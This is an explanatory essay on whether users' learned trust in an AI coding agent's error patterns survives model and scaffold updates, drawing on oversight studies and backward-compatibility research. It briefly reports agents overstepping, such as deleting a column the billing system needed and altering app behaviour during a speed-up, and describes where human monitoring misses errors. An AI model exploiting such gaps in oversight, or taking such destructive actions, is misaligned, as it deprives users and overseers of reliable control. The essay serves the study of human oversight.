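# Do users' learned intuitions about an AI agent's mistakes survive model updates?

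## What users learn about an agent's mistakes, and what an update can change

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. People who work with one for months come to expect certain mistakes, and they step in when they see one coming. But companies release new versions of their agents every few months, and what a user learned about the old version may not be true of the new one. Users' ability to anticipate mistakes may therefore be weaker evidence than some observers think that experienced users can supervise agents adequately.

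Suppose a programmer has used a coding agent for half a year and found that it writes good tests (small programs that check whether other code works) but mishandles changes to the database. Once it deleted a column that the billing system still needed. So she accepts its tests without reading them and checks every database change line by line before it runs. The agent is a model together with its scaffold, the software around the model, which includes its instructions, tools, memory, permission rules and default settings. She can't tell whether the model or the scaffold caused the deletion, and for her purposes it hardly matters, because she has learned how the two behave together.

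Researchers call the line between the jobs this agent gets right and the jobs it gets wrong its error boundary. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) puts it as a question: "When does the AI err?" The programmer's mental model is her belief about where that boundary lies. Because the boundary is a property of the agent, an update can move it without changing her belief.

In experiments with people who took advice from an AI, Bansal and colleagues showed that the shape of the boundary between what the AI gets right and what it gets wrong also affects the mental models people form and how well person and AI perform together. They single out parsimony, or how simply the boundary can be stated, and stochasticity, or how far the errors are a matter of chance. "Good at tests, bad at databases" is a parsimonious boundary. If the agent spoils only some database changes, and nothing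 distinguishes those from the rest, the boundary is also stochastic. An agent's work is harder to divide this way than a piece of advice, since one job may take a hundred actions with the mistake in the ninetieth, so the boundary is a simplification here, though a useful one.

In response to all this, the programmer can accept the agent's work, check it, override it, or interrupt the agent by stopping it while it is working. These actions are her reliance. Reliance is behaviour and trust is an attitude, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, warn against inferring one from the other. Someone can distrust a system but have no choice except to use it. In their terms, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

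The idea of calibrated trust comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people use automated systems, written long before today's agents. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. The programmer has high trust in the agent for tests and low trust for databases, so her trust is calibrated if the agent is in fact good at tests and bad at databases. Lee and See held that people's trust guides how much they rely on a system when it is too complex to understand completely and unanticipated situations come up, which describes her position fairly well.

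Few studies cover people in her position. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis' review, 20 had novice participants, and all 22 were about people making decisions with an AI's help.

### What there is to know about a mistake

The programmer knows which tasks go wrong. An update can make that knowledge obsolete in a very ordinary way. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, gives an example in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). It gave two successive models the job of making all the pages of a web app load faster. Opus 5.5 managed this in 39 of 40 attempts. Its predecessor, Opus 5, gained less speed and changed how the app behaved along the way. Someone who had worked with Opus 5 would have learned to look for altered behaviour after every speed-up, and would have been right to. With Opus 5.5 the same check may be mostly wasted effort. (The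 test is the company's own, and it covers one app.)

She may also have learned warning signs, such as that bad database changes tended to come when the agent had not first opened the file that describes the database's structure. She can watch for that without knowing why it matters. An update can make this sign useless even if the same tasks keep going wrong. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) reports that the new model calls tools less often than Opus 4.6 and reasons more. Opening a file is a tool call. If the agent now opens fewer files even on jobs that go well, her sign no longer separates good runs from bad ones, and she'll either interrupt for nothing or stop paying attention to it.

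Users also learn how bad an agent's mistakes tend to be. A clumsy test wastes ten minutes, while a deleted column may be gone for good. Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 as much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. If that holds outside the company's own tests, a user could be right about where the new model's mistakes fall and still overestimate the damage they do. That error does less harm than the opposite one, in which a user who has seen only small mistakes for a year expects the same from a version that makes large ones.

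### What can change under the user

An update here means any change to the model or the scaffold that can alter what the agent does. Users are most likely to hear about a new model, because the maker gives it a name and a launch post. These posts mainly describe improvements, but an improvement can also upset users' habits. When Opus 4.7 came out, Anthropic wrote that it followed instructions much better, and that prompts written for earlier models could therefore "produce unexpected results". Earlier models had read instructions loosely or skipped parts of them. The new one took them literally, and the company advised users to re-tune their prompts and scaffolds. If the programmer's standing instructions contained a careless line, such as "never touch the configuration files", that the old model mostly ignored, the new model would start following it.

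Users can get a new model without choosing it. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) announced that model as the default on Claude Max, one of the company's paid plans.

Default settings can change with or without a change of model. For a coding agent, the most important one is probably reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before and between actions. With Opus 4.7, Anthropic raised the default in Claude Code to a new level called "xhigh". Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported the change alongside users' complaints that Claude had got worse. Anthropic announced the new default and automatically moved existing users to it unless they had set a level by hand. Two colleagues both running Opus 4.7 could therefore have had agents working at different effort levels, and because performance varies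 with effort, they may have seen different mistakes.

New tools allow mistakes that no user has had a chance to learn. Anthropic's *Release notes* for the Claude apps record that in November 2026 business customers began to get "computer use", which lets Claude see the user's screen and work in desktop programs. A user who has watched an agent edit code for six months has learned little about how it will behave in a desktop spreadsheet. Permission rules also matter, because they determine when the agent must ask the user before acting. Along with Opus 4.7, Anthropic extended "auto mode" to Max subscribers. Auto mode is a version of auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without asking the user to confirm each action.

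The scaffold's instructions are the hardest part of an agent for users to track. A reworded instruction has no name or launch date, and a user will probably learn of it only if a changelog mentions it.

Users can also miss an announcement. The November entries in the *Release notes* cover a new look for the mobile app and meeting notes, but not the two models that the company launched on 9 November, which appeared on its news page. Claude Code has its own changelog. The programmer would have to follow all of these to know what had changed, and even then the entry might describe a feature without describing its effect on the agent's mistakes. A publicly announced change can therefore still be a silent update, meaning one that users don't hear about or whose effect on behaviour nobody describes to them.

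Finally, the user's own tasks change, and no one announces that. When the programmer moves from an internal tool to the payments system, her agent stays the same, but she is now applying her mental model to work on which she has never seen the agent succeed or fail.

### Stable cues and enough feedback

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives the standard account of when to trust an intuition, such as a user's feeling that an agent is about to get something wrong, though the paper is not about AI. Kahneman and Klein, both psychologists, had spent years on opposite sides of the question. Klein had studied fire commanders who could sense that a building was about to collapse, and Kahneman had built a career on demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. Both accepted the view that skilled intuition is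 recognition: a cue in the situation brings back a memory, and the memory supplies the answer.

Reliable intuition requires stable relationships between cues a person could in principle identify and what happens next. To learn those relationships, the person also needs long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in intensive care for newborns had these conditions, and some could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. Stock pickers don't get such conditions, however long they practice. The relationships can be stable even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein say people can develop real skill at poker, since good bets win more often even though any one of them can lose. So users may still be able to learn the patterns of an agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten.

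Even before any update, the programmer's work only partly met the feedback condition. A failing test shows up in seconds, but a faulty database change may surface weeks later as a wrong figure in a report, and that figure could have five other causes.

An update may change cues that had been stable. The programmer had real practice and feedback, but she learned from them which signs went with which mistakes in a system she no longer uses. Her case resembles Kahneman and Klein's example of firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports has been unexpectedly damaged. The fire looks to the crew like others they have fought in tall buildings, but the building will behave differently. Kahneman and Klein use the example to illustrate a missing opportunity to learn, which also fits an update. The new version's cues may be stable, but the user has very little experience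 of them.

The programmer may not feel the difference between a sound intuition about the agent and an unsound one. Kahneman and Klein are firm that confidence is a poor guide, because both kinds of intuition feel the same. They differ in emphasis on how experts deal with this. Klein stresses that real experts notice when a situation is odd and slow down. Kahneman has in mind professionals who are good at some tasks and carry their confidence over to neighbouring tasks where they have no skill. They call this unevenness "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. But Klein's experts need something odd to notice, and an update that changes how often the agent's database code is wrong, without changing how the code looks, gives the programmer no sign that anything has changed.

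### How often one maker's models change

How much this matters depends on how long a version lasts compared with how long users take to learn it. Anthropic, for example, replaced its Opus model five times in 302 days, or about once every 60 days. Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, 2025), followed by 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and, on 22 September 2026, 5.5. Opus 4.7 lasted 42 days, from 16 April until 4.8 came out on 28 May (Axios, *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8*, 2026). The next two versions lasted 57 and 60 days.

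Anthropic then released other models but no new Opus. CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* reports that Haiku 5.5, from the company's cheapest tier, came out in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, its most capable models, on 9 November. A comparison published after that launch, Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5*, still lists Opus 5.5 as the current Opus. Releases may slow further, since HotNews.ro's *Anthropic amână lansarea noilor modele AI pentru măsuri de siguranță suplimentară* reports that the company moved the early training of its next model from November to January to allow more time for safety work.

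Scaffolds change much more often than models. In the week Opus 4.7 was released, Claude Code went from version 2.1.105 to 2.1.113, according to Anthropic's *Week 16 · April 13–17, 2026* (2026). Since November, users of the Claude desktop app have been able to choose a release channel that updates about once a day, though the default channel updates less often. Most of these versions probably don't change the agent's mistakes. A new model may not change them either, for a given user's tasks, so 60 days is only how often her knowledge might go out of date.

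Sixty days is a short time to learn about anything the programmer does rarely. Suppose she makes two database changes a week and the old model got about one in six wrong. In 60 days with the new model she would see about 17 changes and, if the failure rate stayed the same, about three failures. But three failures in 17 changes are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 4% to about 43% (95% confidence interval), so she couldn't tell whether the new model was better or worse than the old one before the next model arrived. She could learn much more about tests, because at twenty each working day she would have more than 800 to judge by in the same period. But she would have to read some of them, and she usually lets them through unread.

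## The view that experienced users know when to step in

The programmer could still supervise her agent well without knowing how often it gets database changes wrong, if she watches it work, notices when it starts to make a mistake, and stops it. Some researchers think experienced users do roughly this, and can let many of an agent's actions run without reading them because they have learned when to step in.

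The main evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions with the company's models. More experienced Claude Code users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more often. Anthropic suggested that they might interrupt more because they have "more honed instincts for when their intervention is needed". It concluded that experienced users "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight", and that good oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters but doesn't require approving every action.

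Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) found something similar through field observations and a survey in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. Experienced developers rarely did "vibe coding", which means telling an AI what you want and accepting the result without reading much of it. They steered the agent as it worked and edited its output because they thought code written in one go was unreliable.

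### From approving to monitoring

Claude Code's records are divided into sessions, each of which can contain many turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. Full auto-approve is off by default.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of them. That share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. These figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so none was more than five months old when Anthropic published the data. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five sessions a day.

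Anthropic attributes the two increases to a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action before it happens, so they have little reason to stop the agent partway through. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. In her first week, the programmer would have read every command and clicked "yes". By the fifth month, she lets the agent work, checks the log occasionally, and stops it when she sees it heading for the billing tables.

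She may not have given up much when she stopped approving each action. Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and many stop paying close attention to them. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of how people make permission decisions, often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. Another felt that following the agent too closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it. Selective monitoring could well be better than approving requests with so little attention.

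Interrupting the agent is also only part of what careful users do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. They found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent started, planning the work with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result. A programmer who has locked her agent out of the live database doesn't need to interrupt it there, so a count of interruptions understates how careful she is.

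Anthropic concludes from this that governments should not require humans to approve every action, since such rules would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants the focus to be on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene effectively. Anthropic may be right about approvals, but its alternative depends on users stepping in at the right moments, and there is much less evidence that they do.

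### What an interruption rate leaves out

Suppose two users each work through 1,000 turns, the agent makes a serious mistake in 50 of them, and each user interrupts 90 times, matching Anthropic's 9% rate. The first user catches 45 of the 50 mistakes and interrupts needlessly 45 times. The second catches five, about as many as she would by interrupting at random, and interrupts needlessly 85 times. Because their interruption rates are identical, telling them apart requires knowing which turns contained mistakes, including the ones nobody stopped.

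To learn why people interrupt, Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had all the help they needed (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Only the first group clearly includes people who saw a mistake, and it also includes people who had forgotten to tell the agent something. The sample pools new and experienced users, so it can't show whether experienced users' extra interruptions were corrections.

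Developers' own accounts give the view more support. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, who reported stepping in when the agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. A supervisor should step in at those moments, but the reports cover only the interventions users remember making and leave out those they should have made but didn't.

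Users who auto-approve more also have more actions to interrupt. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one when the agent asks. With auto-approve on, she can object only by interrupting, so she'll interrupt more even if her judgment hasn't changed. For a rough estimate of how much of the rise this could explain, suppose users interrupt at one fixed rate with auto-approve on and at a lower fixed rate with it off, regardless of experience. If those rates were 21% and 1%, moving from 20% to 40% auto-approve would produce the whole rise from 5% to 9%. A gap that wide is hard to believe, but a gap of ten percentage points is more plausible and would explain half the rise.

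Anthropic gives further reasons for caution. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. The default settings push beginners towards approving each action, so some of the change may come from the product's design. Software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test it and compare versions before they release it. The same shift may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The interruption rate may already be levelling off among the heaviest users, though there are too few of them to be sure.

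The size of the effect is also debatable. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported the same figures under a heading stating that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". A rise from 5% to 9% nearly doubles the interruption rate but adds only four interruptions per hundred turns.

### Who becomes an experienced user

People with 750 sessions are not a fair sample of everyone who once had ten. Many others will have disliked the agent and left, or used it only once a week. If those who stayed had been confident, hands-on users from the start, the average would rise with experience even if no one had learned anything. Those who stayed may also know their own field better. Anthropic has found elsewhere that domain experts recover more easily from errors and misunderstandings, which is a different skill from knowing one agent's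 habits.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by following the same people over time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at one company for 28 months, from before most of them used AI until AI tools wrote most of their code. That study covers output and code review, but a similar study of interruptions would be very useful.

Anthropic's figures for its own staff come closer to measuring results. Between August and December 2025, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while Claude Code's success rate doubled on the most challenging of four categories of work, with Claude judging which tasks had succeeded. This is encouraging about the agent, but it complicates the use of interruptions as evidence of skill. Anthropic takes more interruptions among customers as a possible sign of skill, and fewer among staff as a sign that things are going well.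 Both readings could be right, since a better agent needs less correcting, and the customer figure is per turn while the staff figure is per session. But then the number of interruptions isn't enough to judge whether supervision is good.

### The mistakes nobody stops

Users don't interrupt an agent over a mistake they miss. When the programmer's agent deleted the column that billing needed, the records of that turn would have looked like those of any successful one. Experienced users know about this problem. *Hedwig* (2026), a proposal for adjusting how much freedom coding agents get, surveyed 21 of them, and their most common worry, named by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review.

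Some of their habits make such misses more likely. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed wanted oversight that was efficient rather than perfect, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was right. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code, so reading the code carefully afterwards may not reveal it. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions without a close look.

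Wu and colleagues' survey also found that autonomy varied much more from one developer to the next than from one activity to the next. If users knew where their agents go wrong, they would presumably give them more freedom on some jobs than on others, as the programmer does with tests and databases. The result may therefore mean that a person's general attitude to agents matters more than knowledge of particular weaknesses. But developers work with different agents on different code. If one person's agent is bad at databases and another's is bad at tests, those differences would largely cancel out in a comparison of activities across the whole group.

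Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomized trial that offers some evidence on whether experts push back. In the trial, 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a statistical analysis of whether a fictional advice programme for farms was working (Mediafax, *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*). The analysis involved four decisions about method, each with two reasonable options, and the researchers had the agent argue for one, picked at random. Without the agent's influence, the analysts should have agreed with it about half the time, but they agreed 86% of the time. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it argued for their own choice.

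The trial doesn't show that these analysts would have missed a real error. Both options were defensible, and the researchers told the agent to change its position if the evidence went against it. The analysts were also experts in statistics, not necessarily in this agent's habits. Still, 52% of those who answered a questionnaire afterwards thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's. Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence seems to apply, since people can defer heavily to an agent and still feel they made the decisions.

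The argument from interruptions lacks a direct measure of whether people stop the actions that need stopping. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how well the company can oversee and intervene in what agents do on its own systems. That is closer to the measure needed, though it won't reveal much about customers who have auto-approve on.

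### Longer turns across model releases

The evidence so far doesn't separate a user's knowledge of one model from her knowledge of the next, but another part of Anthropic's autonomy study comes closer. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns have grown. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly, without a jump when a new model came out.

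Anthropic reasons that if better models alone had caused the rise, it should have jumped at each model launch. It thinks the steady rise probably comes from a mix of heavy users building trust, people attempting more ambitious tasks, and product improvements. It also infers that models could already handle more independence than users were giving them.

If trust did grow smoothly through the releases, users may have been right to carry it over from one model to the next. Opus 4.5 came out in November, in the middle of this period. If it made the same kinds of mistakes as the model before it, or fewer, users had no reason to rebuild their trust, and those who kept giving the agent longer jobs were well calibrated.

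The same line could also mean that users didn't re-test their expectations after each release. Users who did would probably have given the new model shorter jobs for a week or two. If many heavy users had done this, the longest turns should have dipped after each release, and Anthropic reports no such dip. On this reading, users trusted the new model as much as the old one without checking, and if it was better, they were right only by luck.

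The line can't show which of these happened. It is a seven-day average over all users, who may switch models at different times, so even fairly widespread caution might not be visible in it. The line may also reflect changes in who uses the product and what they use it for. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and Anthropic suspects that this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Similar changes could have hidden a dip in November. A better test would compare the same users just before and just after a release, and measure how often each model failed at their tasks.

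The figures on interruptions have a related weakness. An account opened in late September could reach ten sessions within days but would take months to reach 750, so the experienced users in the data were, on average, working with later models than the beginners. Some of the difference between 5% and 9% could therefore come from changes in the model or the scaffold rather than from what users learned.

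### Reviews of finished work

If long experience with agents made people complacent, it might show in how they review code. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, ESEM 2026) compared the records of 669 developers across 103 code repositories before and after agents began contributing. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, as a theory of complacency would predict.

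But Awan also had a comparison group of 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity, and their reviews changed in the same way. Awan therefore attributes the decline to wider trends in software development, so it is no longer good evidence against experienced users. AI may still have contributed to those trends, because developers whose repositories contain no agent's work may use AI elsewhere.

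The changes that did seem to come from agents were mostly good. Testing improved a little on all three of Awan's measures, and descriptions of proposed code changes became 76.8% longer. But agents can write these descriptions, so the longer ones may not have taken developers any effort.

Larger data from companies show a different pattern in reviews. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted them later. After agents arrived, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. These reviewers don't seem to have been approving the agents' work without checking it. They may have been reading more carefully than before, or the agents may have given them more to object to.

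## The view that an update can break learned trust without warning

The programmer reads her agent's database changes carefully but accepts its tests without reading them. Suppose a new model makes no mistakes with databases but writes a few bad tests. She will keep checking the database changes, which no longer need it, and miss the mistakes in the tests. More mistakes could then remain in her code even if the new model makes fewer than the old one did.

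Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argued in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that an update can break learned trust without warning in any AI that people learn to trust selectively. An update that makes the AI more accurate can still make the person and the AI together do worse, because the new version may make mistakes on cases the old one got right, and the person may have stopped checking those cases. They studied people who take advice from a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, and none of their evidence comes from agents.

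### A more accurate model that lets more errors through

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the same work, gives the example of a hospital doctor who uses a classifier to predict which patients will soon be readmitted, so that she can enrol them in a costly support programme. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. Then the developer replaces the model, which was 95% accurate, with one that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients. Because she doesn't know about the new errors, she makes some wrong decisions. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), an account of the research for general readers, has nearly the same example with a model that helps to diagnose patients.

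Some invented counts show how large the effect could be. Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients with each model. The old model makes 50 errors, all on younger patients, whose cases she checks herself, and she catches every error. The new model makes 20 errors, all on elderly patients, for whom she accepts the model's predictions, so she catches none. The model's errors have fallen by 60%, while the errors that reach patients have risen from none to 20. The example assumes which age group the errors affect, because the two accuracy figures don't determine this.

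A less extreme arrangement can produce the same result. Suppose half the patients are elderly, and only five of the old model's 50 errors concerned them. The doctor trusted the old model on elderly patients because it made unusually few errors there, so those five got through. If the new model's 20 errors fall evenly across all patients, ten concern the elderly, and if the doctor still trusts the model on them, twice as many errors get through as before. A new model that errs equally often everywhere can easily be worse than the old one in the group where the doctor learned to trust it, even if it is much better overall.

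In the first version of the example, the update would help a newly hired doctor who accepts every prediction, because the errors she lets through would fall from 50 to 20. A doctor who checks every prediction would let none through with either model. Only the experienced doctor, who chose which predictions to check based on what she had learned, would be worse off. This is a problem for the view that experienced users supervise well because they know what they can leave unread.

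### Compatibility with one user or with all of them

In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if programs that relied on the old version still work with the new one. Bansal and colleagues define something similar for a user's trust. Let *R*₁ be the set of cases the old version of the AI gets right, *R*₂ the set the new version gets right, and *T* the set on which the user trusts the AI. An update is locally compatible with the user's mental model if

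$$T \cap R_1 \subseteq R_2$$

In words, wherever the user trusts the AI and the old version was right, the new version is right too. A globally compatible update meets a stricter condition, which doesn't mention the user:

$$R_1 \subseteq R_2$$

Here the new version must be right on every case the old one got right. Such an update is locally compatible for every user, whatever they believe.

Suppose that after an update, the programmer's agent makes mistakes on some kinds of database change that the old version handled correctly. The update is locally compatible for her, because she checks every database change anyway, but not for a colleague who accepts them without checking. A company with many customers may find it too difficult to track what each of them trusts, so Bansal and colleagues propose the global condition as an alternative.

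Both conditions protect users from trusting too much but not from trusting too little. If the new agent stops making database mistakes and is otherwise unchanged, the update is globally compatible, yet the programmer's belief about databases is now false. She will waste time on checks, but she won't let any new errors through. The conditions also don't cover mistakes the old version was already making in work she trusted.

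Few real updates are right on every case their predecessor got right, so the researchers measure how close an update comes. Their compatibility score is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

$$C=\frac{|R_1 \cap R_2|}{|R_1|}$$

The bars stand for the number of cases in a set. An update with no new errors scores 1. In the hospital example, the old model was right about 950 patients and the new one is wrong about 20 of those, so the score is 930/950, or about 0.98.

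### Why a high score can mislead

In this example, all of the new model's errors are new, and the doctor misses every one. The score is still 0.98, which sounds excellent but is the lowest that two models with these accuracies can have.

To see why, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of cases that the old and new versions get right. The new version gets a share 1 − *p*₂ wrong. At worst, all of those errors fall on cases the old version got right, which leaves *p*₁ − (1 − *p*₂) as the share that both get right. Dividing by *p*₁ gives the floor:

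$$C_{\min}=\frac{p_1+p_2-1}{p_1}$$

If the two accuracies add up to less than 1, the floor is 0. For accuracies of 0.95 and 0.98, the floor is 0.93/0.95, or about 0.98. For two models that are each right 99% of the time, it is about 0.99. The score can be 0 only if the new version is wrong on everything the old one got right, which can't happen with accurate models. Bansal and colleagues' statement that the score will be 0 if all the errors are new is therefore false for such models.

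Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), three of whom had worked on the original research, point out in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* that an almost perfect new model may score high even if most of its errors are new. They add a second measure, the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made. In the hospital example that share is 0 out of 20. A developer who saw this alongside the score of 0.98 would at least know that all the remaining errors were new to users.

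Neither number reflects what a particular user checks. The programmer would want to know how many new errors are in work she no longer reads, and a developer can't work that out from test results alone.

### An update in the middle of a game

The researchers built an online game to test whether incompatible updates hurt people's results. Bansal's (2021) doctoral dissertation, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, describes the experiment in detail. Paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had to decide whether box-like objects were defective. For each object, the AI recommended an answer. The worker could accept it or press "compute", which always produced the right answer but earned nothing.

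Accepting a correct recommendation earned $0.04, and accepting a wrong one cost $0.16. At the AI's initial accuracy of 80%, accepting every recommendation would earn nothing on average, as would computing every answer. Workers could therefore make money only by learning when the AI was wrong. Its mistakes followed a rule based on visible features, so one worker's AI might err on blue squares and another's on red circles. Because the right answers were random, workers could get better at judging the AI but not the boxes.

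The game ran for 150 rounds. At round 75 the researchers updated the AI to a version that was 85% accurate and divided the workers into three groups. For the first group, the rule behind the mistakes stayed the same. The second group got a compatible update with a narrower rule, so an AI that had erred on all blue squares might now err only on small ones. The third group got an incompatible update that made the AI err on objects it had previously got right.

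Compatible updates raised workers' scores. The incompatible update left workers with lower scores than they would have had with the old, less accurate AI, according to the researchers' baseline. Workers in that group had learned the original rule, and their scores had steadied. After the update, they lost money while they learned the new rule, and then their scores steadied again before the game ended.

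After an update, a worker who keeps using an outdated rule for when the AI errs can earn less than a newcomer who accepts all its advice. Before the update, a worker who knew the rule perfectly would earn an average of 3.2 cents a round. Suppose the update then moved all the AI's mistakes onto objects for which she was used to accepting its advice, which is the worst case and may be harsher than what the workers faced. If she carried on as before, she would compute needlessly in 20% of rounds, accept correct advice in 65% and accept wrong advice in 15%, earning an average of 0.2 cents a round. A newcomer who accepted everything from the same AI would earn 1 cent a round.

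Once she had learned the new rule perfectly, she would earn 3.4 cents a round, only 0.2 cents more than before the update. Each round she plays by the old rule after the update costs her 3 cents compared with keeping the old AI, and she needs 15 rounds with the better AI to earn that back. The time between updates therefore matters, because if the next incompatible update arrives before she has recovered the loss, she would have been better off with the original AI. These figures depend on the steep penalty, which the researchers chose to imitate high-stakes work.

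The baseline is the weakest part of the comparison. The researchers took scores from earlier games that had no update and assumed that workers would have stayed at the same level after round 75. If scores would have kept rising, the incompatible update did more damage than the comparison suggests. If boredom would have lowered them, it did less. The researchers had also hired 25 workers per condition for the earlier games and dropped the bottom quarter as spammers, which probably removed some honest slow learners and so raised the baseline. The difference between the compatible and incompatible groups is a firmer result because it doesn't depend on the baseline.

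### What ordinary retraining does

Bansal and colleagues designed the game's updates to be compatible or incompatible, so the game can't show which kind developers usually produce. To find out, they trained classifiers on 200 examples, trained new versions on 5,000, and compared the two. They did this for three tasks: predicting whether a convict would commit another crime, a borrower would fail to repay a loan, or a patient would die in hospital. They used logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted factors, and a multi-layer perceptron, a basic neural network.

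Performance is measured by the area under the ROC curve. For the hospital task, this is the chance that the classifier assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The results are averages over 500 runs.

| Classifier | Task | Performance, old version | Performance, new version | Compatibility score |
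|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Hospital mortality | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Hospital mortality | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every new version performed better, yet the compatibility scores ran from only 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest was for logistic regression on hospital mortality, where the new version was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. Standard training rewards a model for right answers and ignores which answers its predecessor got right, so nothing in it favours compatibility. (The same researchers propose a training method that penalises new errors.)

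These scores can't carry over to more accurate systems. If the old version was right on 70% of cases and the new one was wrong on 60% of those, the new one was wrong on at least 42% of all cases. More generally, a pair of classifiers can score 0.40 only if at least one of them is right on no more than 62.5% of cases. The mortality classifier had become better at ranking patients by risk, but its yes-or-no answers must have been poor either before or after the update. In more accurate systems, the problem is the one in the hospital example, where few errors remain but users don't expect them.

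New errors can appear even when a developer changes nothing on purpose. Srivastava and colleagues trained a logistic regression model for credit risk twice on the same data, varying only the random starting point and the order of the examples. Both versions averaged 70.5% accuracy, but the second got about one in 18 of the first version's correct cases wrong (a compatibility score of 94.5%).

They also tried improving a model in a common way, by training it on much more data of lower quality. The new version was often noticeably less compatible, even when it was more accurate, and its new errors tended to fall where the bad data was concentrated. This supports an important part of the hospital example. If the new training data mislabelled many elderly patients, the new model's errors could well cluster among them, and the doctor would be trusting it where it was most often wrong. But the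 researchers added the bad data themselves and tested fairly small models on tasks such as recognising digits and rating film reviews.

### When users know that something has changed

The philosophical paper *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to understand how or why an update has changed what a system does. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and accepts its diagnosis. After an update, she sees a second patient whose case is the same in every relevant respect, and the system gives a different diagnosis. She can see that the diagnoses conflict but not which is right, so a warning about the update might not be enough to help her.

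In the hospital example, choosing the newer version would be a mistake for elderly patients, even though it is more accurate overall. The old model made no errors about them, and the new one makes 20. Hatherley makes a similar point about deciding whether to trust a doctor or a machine. The one that is more reliable across the whole population may be less reliable for a particular group of patients, and it may not be obvious which comparison to use.

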